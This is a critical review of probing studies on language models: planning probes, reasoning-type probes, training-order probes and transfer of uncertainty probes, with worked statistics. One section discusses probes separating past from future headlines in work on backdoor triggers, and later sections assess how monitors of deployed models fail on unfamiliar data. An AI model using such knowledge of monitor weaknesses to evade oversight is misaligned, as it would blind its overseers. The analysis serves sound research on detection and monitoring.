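In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared linear probes with a baseline that used only how common each token was. They had three open models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and trained the probes to predict the token k steps ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's five most likely. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer of the three models.

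They take this as confirmation that hidden states don't generally contain information about distant tokens. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. A probe for Qwen3-32B, one of their models, needs a weight for every combination of the 5,120 numbers in a hidden state and the 151,936 possible tokens, or about 778 million weights. If the 1,000 training passages were as long as the test passages, they supplied only about 105,000 examples. With so few examples, the probe might miss a faint signal about the eighth token.

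The probes did beat the word-frequency baseline at short distances, but that baseline is too weak there because it doesn't use the current token. A probe can predict that "or" will soon follow "either" even if the model has not planned ahead. A better baseline would predict the later token from the last few words of the text.

The test on ordinary text served as a negative control for an experiment on rhyming couplets. The model received a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and wrote the second. A probe at the line break then predicted the last word of the second line. That word came eight tokens later on average, yet the probe did far better than the eight-token probe on ordinary text. However, the rhyming word is easier to predict, because anyone who sees only "fright" can guess "night" or "light", while nothing comparable narrows down the token eight places ahead in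 ordinary text. The natural baseline would have been a predictor that knows only the last word of the first line.

Comparing neighbouring positions avoids this problem because the target stays the same. In the Gemma-3 models, the probe at the line break was more accurate than the probe one token later, by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest, Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not clearly above zero. Each figure is the largest gap over all layers, measured on only 200 test couplets. Picking the largest of many noisy differences inflates the figure, but not by enough to explain a gap of 0.38, so information about the rhyme is concentrated at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. As Ma and Rui point out, a probe alone can't show whether a model uses this information or attention has merely copied it from the rhyme word. They tested this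 by replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then often switched to the new rhyme, while the other models rarely did.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained probes as a comparison for their compressed codes, but the results were inconclusive. The probes were small neural networks that received the hidden states of every layer and every earlier token in a 24-layer model trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. They predicted the next token clearly better than random guessing, but did not do clearly better than guessing on the tokens after it. When the probes predicted a later hidden state instead of a token, their error was about the same however far ahead that state was.

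Such a failure could mean that the model doesn't look ahead in this grammar, or that the probe can't handle its input, which is already about 393,000 numbers with 16 tokens of context. Testing the same probe on a task that the model can't do without looking ahead would provide a positive control and help to tell which explanation is right. The paper includes a promising candidate, finding a path through a network of numbered points, but its probing experiments use only the grammar. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also argue that a linear probe could not have done better, because it is a special case of their neural network. That is true with unlimited data, but with limited data a smaller probe often does better because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the sample.

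They add an example of how raw errors mislead. Let X be a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the constant target perfectly and the other badly, although X is informative only about the other. Comparing each probe with the simplest baseline, which always predicts the target's average, corrects this. On the constant target, both have zero error. On the other target, the best probe predicts X/2 and has a mean squared error of 8.3, against 10.4 for the baseline, which gives an R² of 0.20.

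Code contains much stronger cues than word frequency. In the temporal-awareness project's code-writing test, predictions based on a function's name and inputs were as accurate as the probe's. *What is temporal awareness?* gives no accuracies and doesn't name the model, and the test is unpublished, so this evidence is anecdotal. The result is plausible, though, because a function called is_prime will almost certainly return true or false, and one called sort_by_date will probably call a sorting routine. The project now runs a "baseline staircase" on every probe.

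The tie doesn't rule out a plan either. A model could form one from the function's name, and then both the name and the hidden states would predict the output. Renaming every function "f" and its inputs "a" and "b" would remove those clues and leave only the description of the task. If the probe then beat a text-only predictor, its score would be stronger evidence of a plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, look for planning in Gemma-2-2B with interventions instead of trained probes, but they also have to rule out other explanations. They exclude every case in which the future token already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to it there. This rule catches only exact repeats. For example, they count the "1" as planned in code that sorts pairs by their second element, but the word "second" in a task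 description would already point to the 1, because Python numbers elements from 0.

Another of their cases shows why to check when information becomes available. For a function that computes the n-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, they trace a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. If the request had the usual wording, "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet processed "tetrahedral" at that point and could not have been planning the formula. Likewise, a probe that succeeds at a token before the relevant information has appeared must be reading something else.

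### A perfect score on reasoning type

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) warn about probes whose classes come from different datasets. They gave 750 questions to Qwen3-14B, 250 from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation for two observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 classified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

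The benchmarks also differ in subject, wording and format. LogiQA and ARC questions have four answer options and αNLI questions have two. Sahoo and colleagues therefore fitted a ridge regression that predicted each hidden state from its dataset, the number of options and the model's response length. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the separation entirely.

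That conclusion doesn't follow, because every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. The dataset and the label are the same variable under two names, so removing one removes the other. The effect on the probe can be worked out exactly. Knowing only the dataset, an ordinary regression predicts the average hidden state of that dataset, and the remainder for a question with hidden state h is

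r = h − (average of h in its dataset)

These remainders average zero in every dataset, and so in every reasoning type. Adding the number of options and the response length to the regression doesn't change this. Now consider a logistic-regression probe with all its weights at zero, which gives each class k a probability pₖ equal to its share of the questions. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights for class k is

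−Σᵢ (yᵢₖ − pₖ) rᵢ

where yᵢₖ is 1 if question i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The sum is zero, because the remainders cancel within every class. The loss has a single minimum value and no false ones, so zero weights are already the best weights and the probe can only guess. The ridge penalty and the division into training and test questions cause small deviations, but the accuracy has to end up near chance.

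This would happen with any label. The procedure would erase even a perfect internal signal for deduction, or for past against future. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work remove only the option count and response length. Their result shows that the design can't distinguish reasoning type from dataset, so the hidden states may still contain more than format.

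The problem doesn't require a perfect overlap. In the worked example in the previous section, the correlation between the rarity of names and the chance of error was 0.9, and the feature with the real signal had an R² of 0.20 by itself. Regressing rarity out of that feature leaves

r₁ = z − 0.9c + noise

whose covariance with z is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and whose variance is 4.19. Its R² for predicting errors is 0.19²/4.19, or less than 0.01. The feature is the same as before, but most of its useful part went out with the confound. With uncorrelated variables, the same procedure would have left the full 0.20. Regressing out a confound therefore works best when the data hardly need it. A drop to chance after removing a strongly correlated confound is not evidence that the signal was never there.

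Sahoo and colleagues also report that a regression given only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy, and they treat this as proof that option count is an easy cue. But with three equal classes, guessing the same class every time also gets 33.3%. A predictor that used the cue would correctly label all 250 two-option questions as abductive. It would also be right on half of the remaining 500, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. The regression evidently failed to use the cue, so its accuracy can't show how much option count contributes.

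A more informative check used only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options. The probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options does not fully explain its accuracy. Differences in subject matter, length, wording or reasoning type could explain the rest.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they took as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. The effect is not large, but with 750 questions it would be about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance. By their own criterion, agreement significantly above chance would mean that the model does adapt its strategy. But the agreement could also come from vocabulary, since a text about competing explanations resembles a description of abduction whatever the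 reasoning behind it.

Their steering test is too small to settle the question. They took at most 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong and pushed the hidden states from one reasoning type towards another. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for pushes in random directions, a difference of about one answer in 15. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

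Separating the two explanations requires different data. One option is to label several reasoning types within a single benchmark. Another is to draw each type from several benchmarks and test the probe on benchmarks it has not seen. Sahoo and colleagues recommend the first, along with new benchmarks in a uniform format. They also advise reporting how well a probe predicts which dataset an example came from. This advice is sound, and it applies to any temporal probe whose "past" examples come from one collection and "future" examples from another.

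### Headlines from the past and the future

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained probes on news headlines to distinguish past events from those after a model's training cutoff. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, but that figure alone is consistent with several explanations.

The most obvious alternative explanation is vocabulary. Headlines from 2020 onwards mention a pandemic that earlier ones do not, and the politicians and companies in the news change over time. A classifier that counts words could use these differences to date headlines without any language model. The probe's accuracy should be compared with that classifier's on the same headlines, and the word counts have to include names, which carry much of the information about the period.

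A subtler explanation is that the probe uses an ordinary date signal. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could recover publication dates from headlines. A probe can use such a date and learn from its labels where the boundary between past and future lies. The model would then represent dates, but the division into past and future would come from the probe. Training the probe on a second model with a later cutoff doesn't rule this out, because the probe would learn the new boundary from the new labels.

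Moving the boundary within one model is a better control. A researcher could train one probe to separate headlines of 2018 from those of 2019, another for 2019 and 2020, and so on. If the model represents the future differently from the past, accuracy should peak at its training cutoff, and the peak should be elsewhere in a model with a different cutoff. A peak caused by the pandemic would appear at the same boundary in both models, and in the word-counting classifier too.

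Familiarity could explain even a peak at the cutoff. A model's training data covers many events from before the cutoff and none from after it, so a probe for "future" may only detect that an event is unfamiliar. One test is to run the probe on obscure or invented headlines set in the past, and if it labels them as future, it is detecting unfamiliarity.

### Names learned early and late

Familiarity is also the main alternative explanation for probe accuracy in the most careful study of a temporal signal so far. In *Fresh in Memory* (ICLR 2026), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about when it learned about something. This is hard to test with an ordinary model because the order of the training data is usually unknown and the text often contains clues to its period. They avoided both problems by controlling the training themselves.

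The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings of letters. For each string they wrote questions and answers, such as which century the person was born in. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on one group after another, for five epochs (passes through the data) each. They then asked the model what each string meant, using wording that was not in the fine-tuning data, and trained probes on its hidden states.

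A linear probe distinguished strings in the first group from strings in the last with over 90% accuracy, when tested on strings from both groups that it had not been trained on. Groups that were closer together in time were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. Accuracy was about 80% with phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" in place of the random strings and varied wording in the training texts, and about 85% for a larger Llama model with a lighter form of fine-tuning.

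Random strings, unlike headlines, leave a text-only predictor with almost nothing to use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues confirmed this with three checks, each of which gave 50%, or chance. Probing the model before any fine-tuning showed that the strings themselves did not reveal the groups. This check serves as the untrained-network control, since everything under study comes from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all six groups mixed together from the start showed that the groups did not differ in content. The third check, shuffling the probe's labels, was almost certain to give chance because the test used new strings. It mainly guards against errors such as the same string appearing in both the training and the test data.

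The checks are strong evidence that the order of training caused the difference, but they don't show which effect of that order the probe detects. A model might be more confident about names it was trained on recently, or its hidden states for those names might be larger, and a probe could detect either.

To test this, they matched the two groups on such properties in a version of the experiment with only two stages. They matched the hidden state's length, its largest value, and the mean, spread and shape of its values. They also matched properties of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, including their entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) and the largest score. They divided each property into intervals and kept equal numbers of early and late names in every combination of intervals. They then trained a probe on the matched names and compared it with one trained on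 a random sample of the same size. Matching made a noticeable difference at only two or three of the last ten token positions, and the probes stayed far above chance at most positions.

The comparison with a random sample matters because matching discards data, and any probe gets worse with less of it. The method is still crude. Dividing each of six properties into just five intervals gives 15,625 combinations, more than the 12,800 names available for training the probe, so the matched sample may be small and unusual. The experiment also matched the two sets of properties separately, never together. Another test generated 20 continuations from each position and matched on how uncertain and varied these were, which lowered the probe's accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence therefore accounts for part of the signal, but apparently not most of it.

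According to the paper's summary, the signal also doesn't seem to come from differences in loss, the error that training reduces. This claim has less support, because none of the matched properties is the loss on the facts about a person. The closest is the likelihood of the preceding tokens. The probe's accuracy could therefore still come from differences in how well the model remembers the facts, since a model that learns six groups in turn will probably have forgotten more about the first than about the last.

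Further experiments narrow down what the probe could be detecting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each group and found that the six averages lay along one direction, in the order the groups were trained on. When they trained the model on an early group again, its average moved to the most recent end, so position along this direction does not track when a name first appeared in training. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five pushed its average further towards the recent end, which suggests that the amount of training also matters. This evidence is ambiguous, because the ten extra epochs also lengthen the time since training on the earlier groups.

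After 30 more epochs of training on all six groups mixed together, a newly trained probe still separated the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, or about 60% with the more natural names. By then the model had seen every group equally recently and equally often, so the difference should have disappeared if the direction measured either recency or amount of training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider whether the direction might reflect the average time of all exposures. The arithmetic speaks against this as well. Counting time in epochs on a single group, the last group's training came 25 epochs after the first group's on average. After m epochs of mixed training the gap between their average exposure times is

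25 × 5/(5 + m)

which is 12.5 for m = 5 and about 3.6 for m = 30. The signal should have gone on shrinking throughout the mixed training, but accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few epochs. They leave a more precise interpretation to future work. In his slides of March 2026, Krasheninnikov (2026), in *Fresh in memory*, still calls "training-order recency" a good interpretation.

Familiarity fits several of these findings better than a timestamp does. Names the model had never seen lay at the far end of the direction, beyond the earliest group. The direction that separates seen from unseen names also put all six groups in the right order. This direction was nearly the same across separate fine-tuning runs with different strings, so it probably existed in the model before any of them. A pretrained model could plausibly have a feature for how familiar a name is. The paper suggests that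 both distinctions may reflect some form of confidence. But familiarity doesn't easily explain the 63% either, unless the early groups remained less familiar after 30 epochs of equal treatment.

The probe detects something tied to the name rather than to the individual fact. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put every person in both of two training stages, with different questions in each. A probe for the stage in which the model had seen a particular question reached only about 60% accuracy, and fell to chance after mixed training. The 90% result therefore doesn't mean that a probe can tell from a model's hidden states when the model learned that someone was born in the 19th century.

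## Transfer tests of uncertainty probes

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on some datasets and score it on others. These tests matter most for uncertainty probes, because anyone monitoring a deployed model will rarely have correctness labels for users' text. Published results on how well these probes transfer vary, partly because of how different the new data were from the training data, and partly because of what researchers compared the probe with and how they decided which answers were correct.

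### The earlier dispute

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) reported that truth probes fail on negated statements. Negation is a demanding test because it reverses the truth of a sentence while leaving most of its words in place. A probe that has only learned which words belong together would rate both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

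Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) changed the training target instead. Their *Semantic Entropy Probes* predict from hidden states how much a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning. Training them requires no reference answers because the target comes from the model's own samples. They presented the method as robust and needing little compute, and tested it on datasets left out of training. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained each probe on one dataset and found that it rarely beat training-free methods on others. The limited transfer they found was mainly between tasks that require similar skills.

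Three other papers from 2025 reported strong transfer. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues measured how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of training examples, and tested this method on a dataset left out of training. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues trained a small transformer on attention patterns and token probabilities, and tested it on synthetic data from new subject areas. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained a linear probe on labels for individual names and other entities in long texts, together with a small adapter that changes the language model.

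### Five kinds of training data

These studies used different probes, datasets and comparisons, so their results can't settle the question. Stacey and colleagues built a test suite, ProbeDrift, to compare methods under the same conditions, and trained over 2,000 probes with it. Three of the six test sets they used have answers that average about two words: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (questions within a conversation). The other three have answers of about 20 to 55 words: PubmedQA (biomedical questions) and the news summaries of XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

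For each test set they trained probes on five different selections of 1,800 examples. For SciQ these were:

- Same dataset: 1,800 SciQ questions.
- Leave-one-out: 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, both questions and summaries.
- One dataset, same task: 1,800 medical questions from MedQUAD.
- Several datasets, different task: 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets.
- One dataset, different task: 1,800 summaries of chats from SamSum.

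Their strongest probe overall, and one of the simplest, was Azaria and Mitchell's small network. It was applied to the model's middle layer, with the hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. The labels came from AlignScore, a small model that rates how consistent an answer is with a reference. The main comparison was with sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. This method involves no training, so its score doesn't depend on the training data. The scores below are PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. A PRR of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

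| | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short answers, last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short answers, sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers, middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
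| Long answers, sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when it was trained on the dataset it was tested on, and then by 0.06. On Gemma-2-9B it did worse even then, scoring 0.58 against 0.64. Stacey and colleagues tried eleven trained methods, some of which incorporate sequence probability. Only one of them beat plain sequence probability under any shift, scoring 0.59 in the leave-one-out test on Llama.

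The five columns don't form a steady scale. On average, probes trained on medical questions did worse on the short-answer question sets than probes trained on summaries. The medical probes scored 0.03 on CoQA, against 0.33 for probes trained on several summary datasets, but they did better on TriviaQA, with 0.46 against 0.36. Whether two datasets share a task is evidently a poor measure of how similar they are. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts mix changes in answer length, subject and difficulty, so the table can't show which of these lowers the scores.

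Small differences between columns also mean little, because each figure comes from one training run. Over five repeated runs on a subset of three datasets, the average fell from 0.36 to 0.31 for leave-one-out and from 0.30 to 0.22 for several datasets from a different task, so the single-run figures were somewhat too high. But the loss of accuracy under shift is much larger than this variation.

The untrained methods were no better on long answers, where none of those tested averaged above 0.10. One reason may be that sequence probability partly measures length, since it is a product of token probabilities and shrinks with every token. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.81, and fifty give 0.005. This can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity, which corrects for length, scored only 0.03 on Llama.

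### What refitting recovers

A probe could fail on new data because the hidden states no longer contain the signal, or because the signal relates differently to correctness. Stacey and colleagues separated these explanations by fitting a strongly constrained linear model to Llama's hidden states, once on the test dataset's own training examples and once on other data. They measured how well the predictions from each fit ranked answers by AlignScore.

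| Test set | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on nine other datasets | Fitted on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation. On PubmedQA the old fits were useless, but a new linear fit found a moderate signal. The researchers concluded that the information remains but its relation to correctness changes. In the theory section's worked example, an old probe also fails where a new one succeeds.

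However, a successful new fit shows only that something in the new hidden states predicts the new labels. This could be a new confound rather than the original signal in a different place. On PubmedQA, for example, some of Llama's answers are a bare "yes" or "no", and these get low AlignScores, so a refitted probe could gain accuracy by detecting terse answers. Stacey and colleagues found that separating these answers from longer ones was not enough for good performance, and that better and worse answers were partly distinguishable among the longer ones too. So style doesn't account for the whole refitted signal.

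Refitting a probe may not require many labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that probes came close to their final accuracy on familiar data after about 128 to 256 labelled examples. Someone with a few hundred labelled answers from the new setting could therefore realistically train a new probe instead of hoping that the old one transfers.

### Choices that matter only after a shift

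Some design choices, most clearly the choice of layer, hardly affect a probe's score on familiar data but matter a lot on new data. Averaged over six models, Stacey and colleagues' probe scored 0.59 on the middle layer and 0.55 on the last when trained on the same dataset. When trained on a different task, it scored 0.20 and 0.05. A researcher who tested only on held-out questions from the training source would therefore see little reason to avoid the last layer, which remains a common choice. The middle layer was not always best. In Qwen-2.5-3B, a small instruction-trained model, the probe did better eight layers later.

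The choice of pooling method also matters more when the probe is trained on a different task. Across the same six models, averaging over all the answer's tokens scored 0.59 and using only the last token scored 0.57 when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. After training on a different task, the scores were 0.20 and 0.08. Including the question's tokens in the average lowered the scores in every setting, probably because it dilutes the answer with text that the model did not write.

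Larger probes did not help, since a linear probe trained iteratively transferred about as well as the four-layer network. Linear probes computed directly from a formula did worse, including ridge regression, the usual method for date probes. On two models, the iteratively trained probe averaged 0.52 on the same dataset and 0.26 after a change of task, while ridge regression averaged 0.44 and 0.11. More data didn't solve the problem either. On Llama, quadrupling the training examples raised the different-task score only from 0.30 to 0.32, and doubling them happened to lower it to 0.17.

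### When the labels cause the failure

All these scores depend on what counts as a correct answer. Stacey and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with labels from AlignScore and with labels from GPT-5 acting as a judge, then scored each probe against both. The results for PubmedQA on Llama differ so much that it's hard to say whether the probe fails:

| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
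|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 supplies all the labels, the probe keeps two thirds of its score on a different task. When tested against AlignScore labels, the same probe does no better than chance even on the dataset it was trained on, so the two sets of labels must measure quite different things on PubmedQA. The bare yes-or-no answers may be part of the reason, since they can be right and still get a low AlignScore. The near-zero scores for long answers in the main table all rely on AlignScore, so they are weaker evidence of probe failure than they appear.

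To find out which labels to trust, one of the researchers compared pairs of answers by hand, with 50 usable pairs from each of three datasets. They used Somers' D, the share of pairs on which the label agrees with the person minus the share on which it disagrees. It was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5 on XSum summaries, and 0.84 and 0.80 on SciQ. The samples are too small to rank the two methods firmly, but they suggest that both are much less reliable on summaries than on SciQ.

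A second check gave a worse result for AlignScore on SciQ, probably because it measured something different. Srey and colleagues had a person label 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, AlignScore's labels matched the person's on 60% of answers, while those of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, used as a judge, matched on 94%. Stacey and colleagues had tested whether AlignScore ranks the better answer higher, leaving out the 81% of SciQ pairs on which the person had no preference. Srey and colleagues instead cut the score at 0.5 and tested whether each answer fell on the right side. A score can rank answers well even when a fixed cut-off misclassifies many of them.

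Language models also make errors as judges. When Srey and colleagues used Gemini to label 104 claims about books, it marked every one as true, so they used a different model, GPT-5.4-Mini, for long texts. They also compared probes trained on different labels, and those trained on Gemini's labels had the highest AUROC. This comparison somewhat favours Gemini because its labels also served as the ground truth in the test.

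A label can also make a useless probe look good. Srey and colleagues describe earlier work by Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), who found that labels and uncertainty scores can share a bias towards answer length. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong whatever their length, and that half of all answers are long. Now let the labelling method also mark 40% of the correct long answers as wrong. Long answers make up 66% of those labelled wrong and 37.5% of those labelled right, so a score that measures nothing but length has an AUROC of

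0.5 + (0.66 − 0.375)/2 ≈ 0.64

A probe that has learned only the bias in its correctness labels would have an AUROC of 0.5 against the true labels. If a new dataset's labels have the same bias, the probe's score will appear to transfer. Santilli and colleagues found that labelling answers with a language model is less prone to this bias than labelling them by word overlap.

### Falling back on sequence probability

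Since sequence probability does well on short answers and doesn't depend on training data, one remedy is to use the probe only where the data look familiar. Stacey and colleagues call their version Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training data, using Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training data vary little. Let R be the answer's rank among the training distances, scaled from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest. The weight on sequence probability is

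W = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the remaining 1 − W. Both scores are first converted to ranks so that they are on the same scale.

This gives the probe very little influence. Even when new answers come from the same source as the training data, about half have R above 0.5, and for these the method gives the probe no weight. For the other half the probe's weight averages a quarter, so the average over all answers is only one eighth.

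On short answers from the same dataset, the combination scored 0.66 on Llama, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability. It scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out test, above sequence probability, and 0.57 under the three other shifts, the same as sequence probability alone. On Gemma, it scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out test, below the 0.64 for sequence probability alone. The combination therefore works mostly by switching the probe off on unfamiliar data. This is useful because a monitor that detects unfamiliar data will do less harm than one that doesn't, but it doesn't make the probe itself transfer.

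The method made the probe worse on long answers. Sequence probability is no better than chance on these answers, and mixing it in lowered the probe's score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and to 0.03 on Gemma. The method also needs a whole set of answers to compute ranks, so a live monitor would have to rank each new answer against a stored collection.

### Features that carry over

Another approach is to change the probe's inputs. Srey and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of 19 kinds of features, including hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities. They used seven datasets, grouped into short questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. On familiar data, plain hidden states and attention features were the hardest to beat. The table gives average AUROC on new datasets for Qwen-3-8B.

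| Feature | New dataset, same group | New dataset, different group |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question against attention to the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| "Internal variance" | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average probability of the likeliest token | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.39 | 0.42 |

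The feature that held up, internal variance, consists of three numbers. Two describe how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the model's token probabilities. A probe with three inputs can learn fewer of a dataset's peculiarities than one with thousands. But when Srey and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the features changed substantially. They conclude that no single feature is best for every model.

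The last two rows seem to conflict with ProbeDrift, where output probabilities were the safest choice. The likely reason is that Srey and colleagues trained a probe on these features too, whereas ProbeDrift decided in advance to count more probable answers as more certain. A probe with a single input has to learn from its training data whether a high value means right or wrong, and the relationship can be reversed on another dataset. Srey and colleagues observed such reversals for other single-number features. Entropy's average AUROC of 0.42 is what one would expect if the learned direction were often wrong, since reversing all the scores would give 0.58.

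They also tested a much larger shift by training probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers and applying them to single factual claims taken from long texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. For text by Qwen-3-8B, the internal-variance probe had an average AUROC of 0.68 over eight subject areas, and a probe on the last hidden state had 0.58. The untrained entropy score also reached 0.68, which is not surprising because entropy is one of the three ingredients of internal variance. On Gemma, two untrained methods slightly outperformed every trained probe, and on Llama the best trained and untrained methods performed equally well. For claims in long texts, training on benchmarks added little to what the model's output probabilities already provided.

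### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

How much a probe adds also varies between models. Dakhmouche and colleagues tested four models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and compared probes with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For Qwen3-8B, a probe on the hidden states raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose only from 0.809 to 0.811. For Ministral-8B, it rose from 0.791 to 0.795, which was not statistically significant. The probe was about as good on Qwen as on Llama, but it added more on Qwen because that model's own confidence was less informative.

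They also proposed a more elaborate method. It fits two sets of regressions, one for right answers and one for wrong, that predict each layer's change from the layer before, then checks which set describes a new answer better. The best version scored 0.829 on Qwen and 0.812 on Llama, only slightly higher than the plain hidden states. Their main experiments use one format at a time, so they don't show whether the advantage on Qwen would hold on a different task.

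*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal is output confidence. The probe's target was the model's loss on each token, meaning how improbable the model found the token that actually came next, rather than whether an answer was correct. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the most likely token. Across 14 models, controlling for both this probability and the size of the hidden state removed 60% of the correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models.

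The remaining correlation depended on the model. In Pythia, a family of open models with a shared training procedure, it was about 0.10 in all three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, too low for Carmichael to count as a signal. Six other configurations had between 0.21 and 0.38. Saved copies of one of the low-scoring models show that the signal was present early in training and then disappeared, while the model's predictions kept improving. Training evidently matters as well as architecture, as Carmichael acknowledges, so the paper's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but only Mistral kept the signal.

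This may help explain why the probe had such a small advantage over sequence probability on Llama-3.1-8B in ProbeDrift. But the two targets differ, and a model with no extra signal about its next token can still have one about whether a whole answer is correct. On long answers from the same model, the probe scored 0.32 while sequence probability was at chance.

Carmichael also applied a probe trained on Wikipedia text to question answering without retraining it. When the probe flagged 20% of cases, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that an output-confidence monitor had missed. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, since flagging a random 20% of all cases would catch about one in five of those errors.

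### Why some studies report good transfer

Stacey and colleagues blame much of the conflict on the choice of shift, which can be checked against their survey of 16 papers published since 2024. Thirteen of the papers tested on shifted data, and in seven of those the proposed method beat, on average, every baseline it was compared with. Four of these seven tested on a different task, which is a severe shift, but so did four of the other six. The choice of shift therefore doesn't separate the papers whose methods succeeded from the rest, at least in this small sample.

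The choice of baseline separates them better. None of the seven papers included as baselines both an untrained score from the model's output probabilities and an ordinary probe on a middle layer, the two strongest simple methods in ProbeDrift. Kossen and colleagues' paper on semantic entropy probes was the only one in the survey to include both, and its method did not beat all its baselines.

The choice of shift explains much of the result that Vazhentsev and colleagues reported. In ProbeDrift, their best hybrid scored 0.59 on Llama in the leave-one-out test, which resembles the test they had used, but −0.14 when trained on medical questions. Their result holds for the conditions they tested, but sequence probability alone scored 0.57 in the leave-one-out test.

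The evidence against the other two papers is less clear, because the retests used the probes differently from how they were designed. Shelmanov and colleagues designed their probe to check individual claims, but Stacey and colleagues applied it to whole answers. It scored 0.63 on the same dataset and 0.17 in the leave-one-out test. Obeso and colleagues' probe looks for invented entities, and Stacey and colleagues treated each answer as a single entity. This probe averaged 0.38 on short answers, in line with other probes after a shift, and −0.02 on long ones. However, it scored only 0.37 on TriviaQA, which was part of its original training data. The simple probe scored twice that when trained on TriviaQA. This suggests that the way the retest used the probe, and not only unfamiliar data, lowered its score. A single score for a whole text is also a poor test of a method meant to find one wrong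 name among 50 words. These results don't rule out that the probe transfers well from one long text to another when it scores each entity separately.

### Popularity, difficulty and topic

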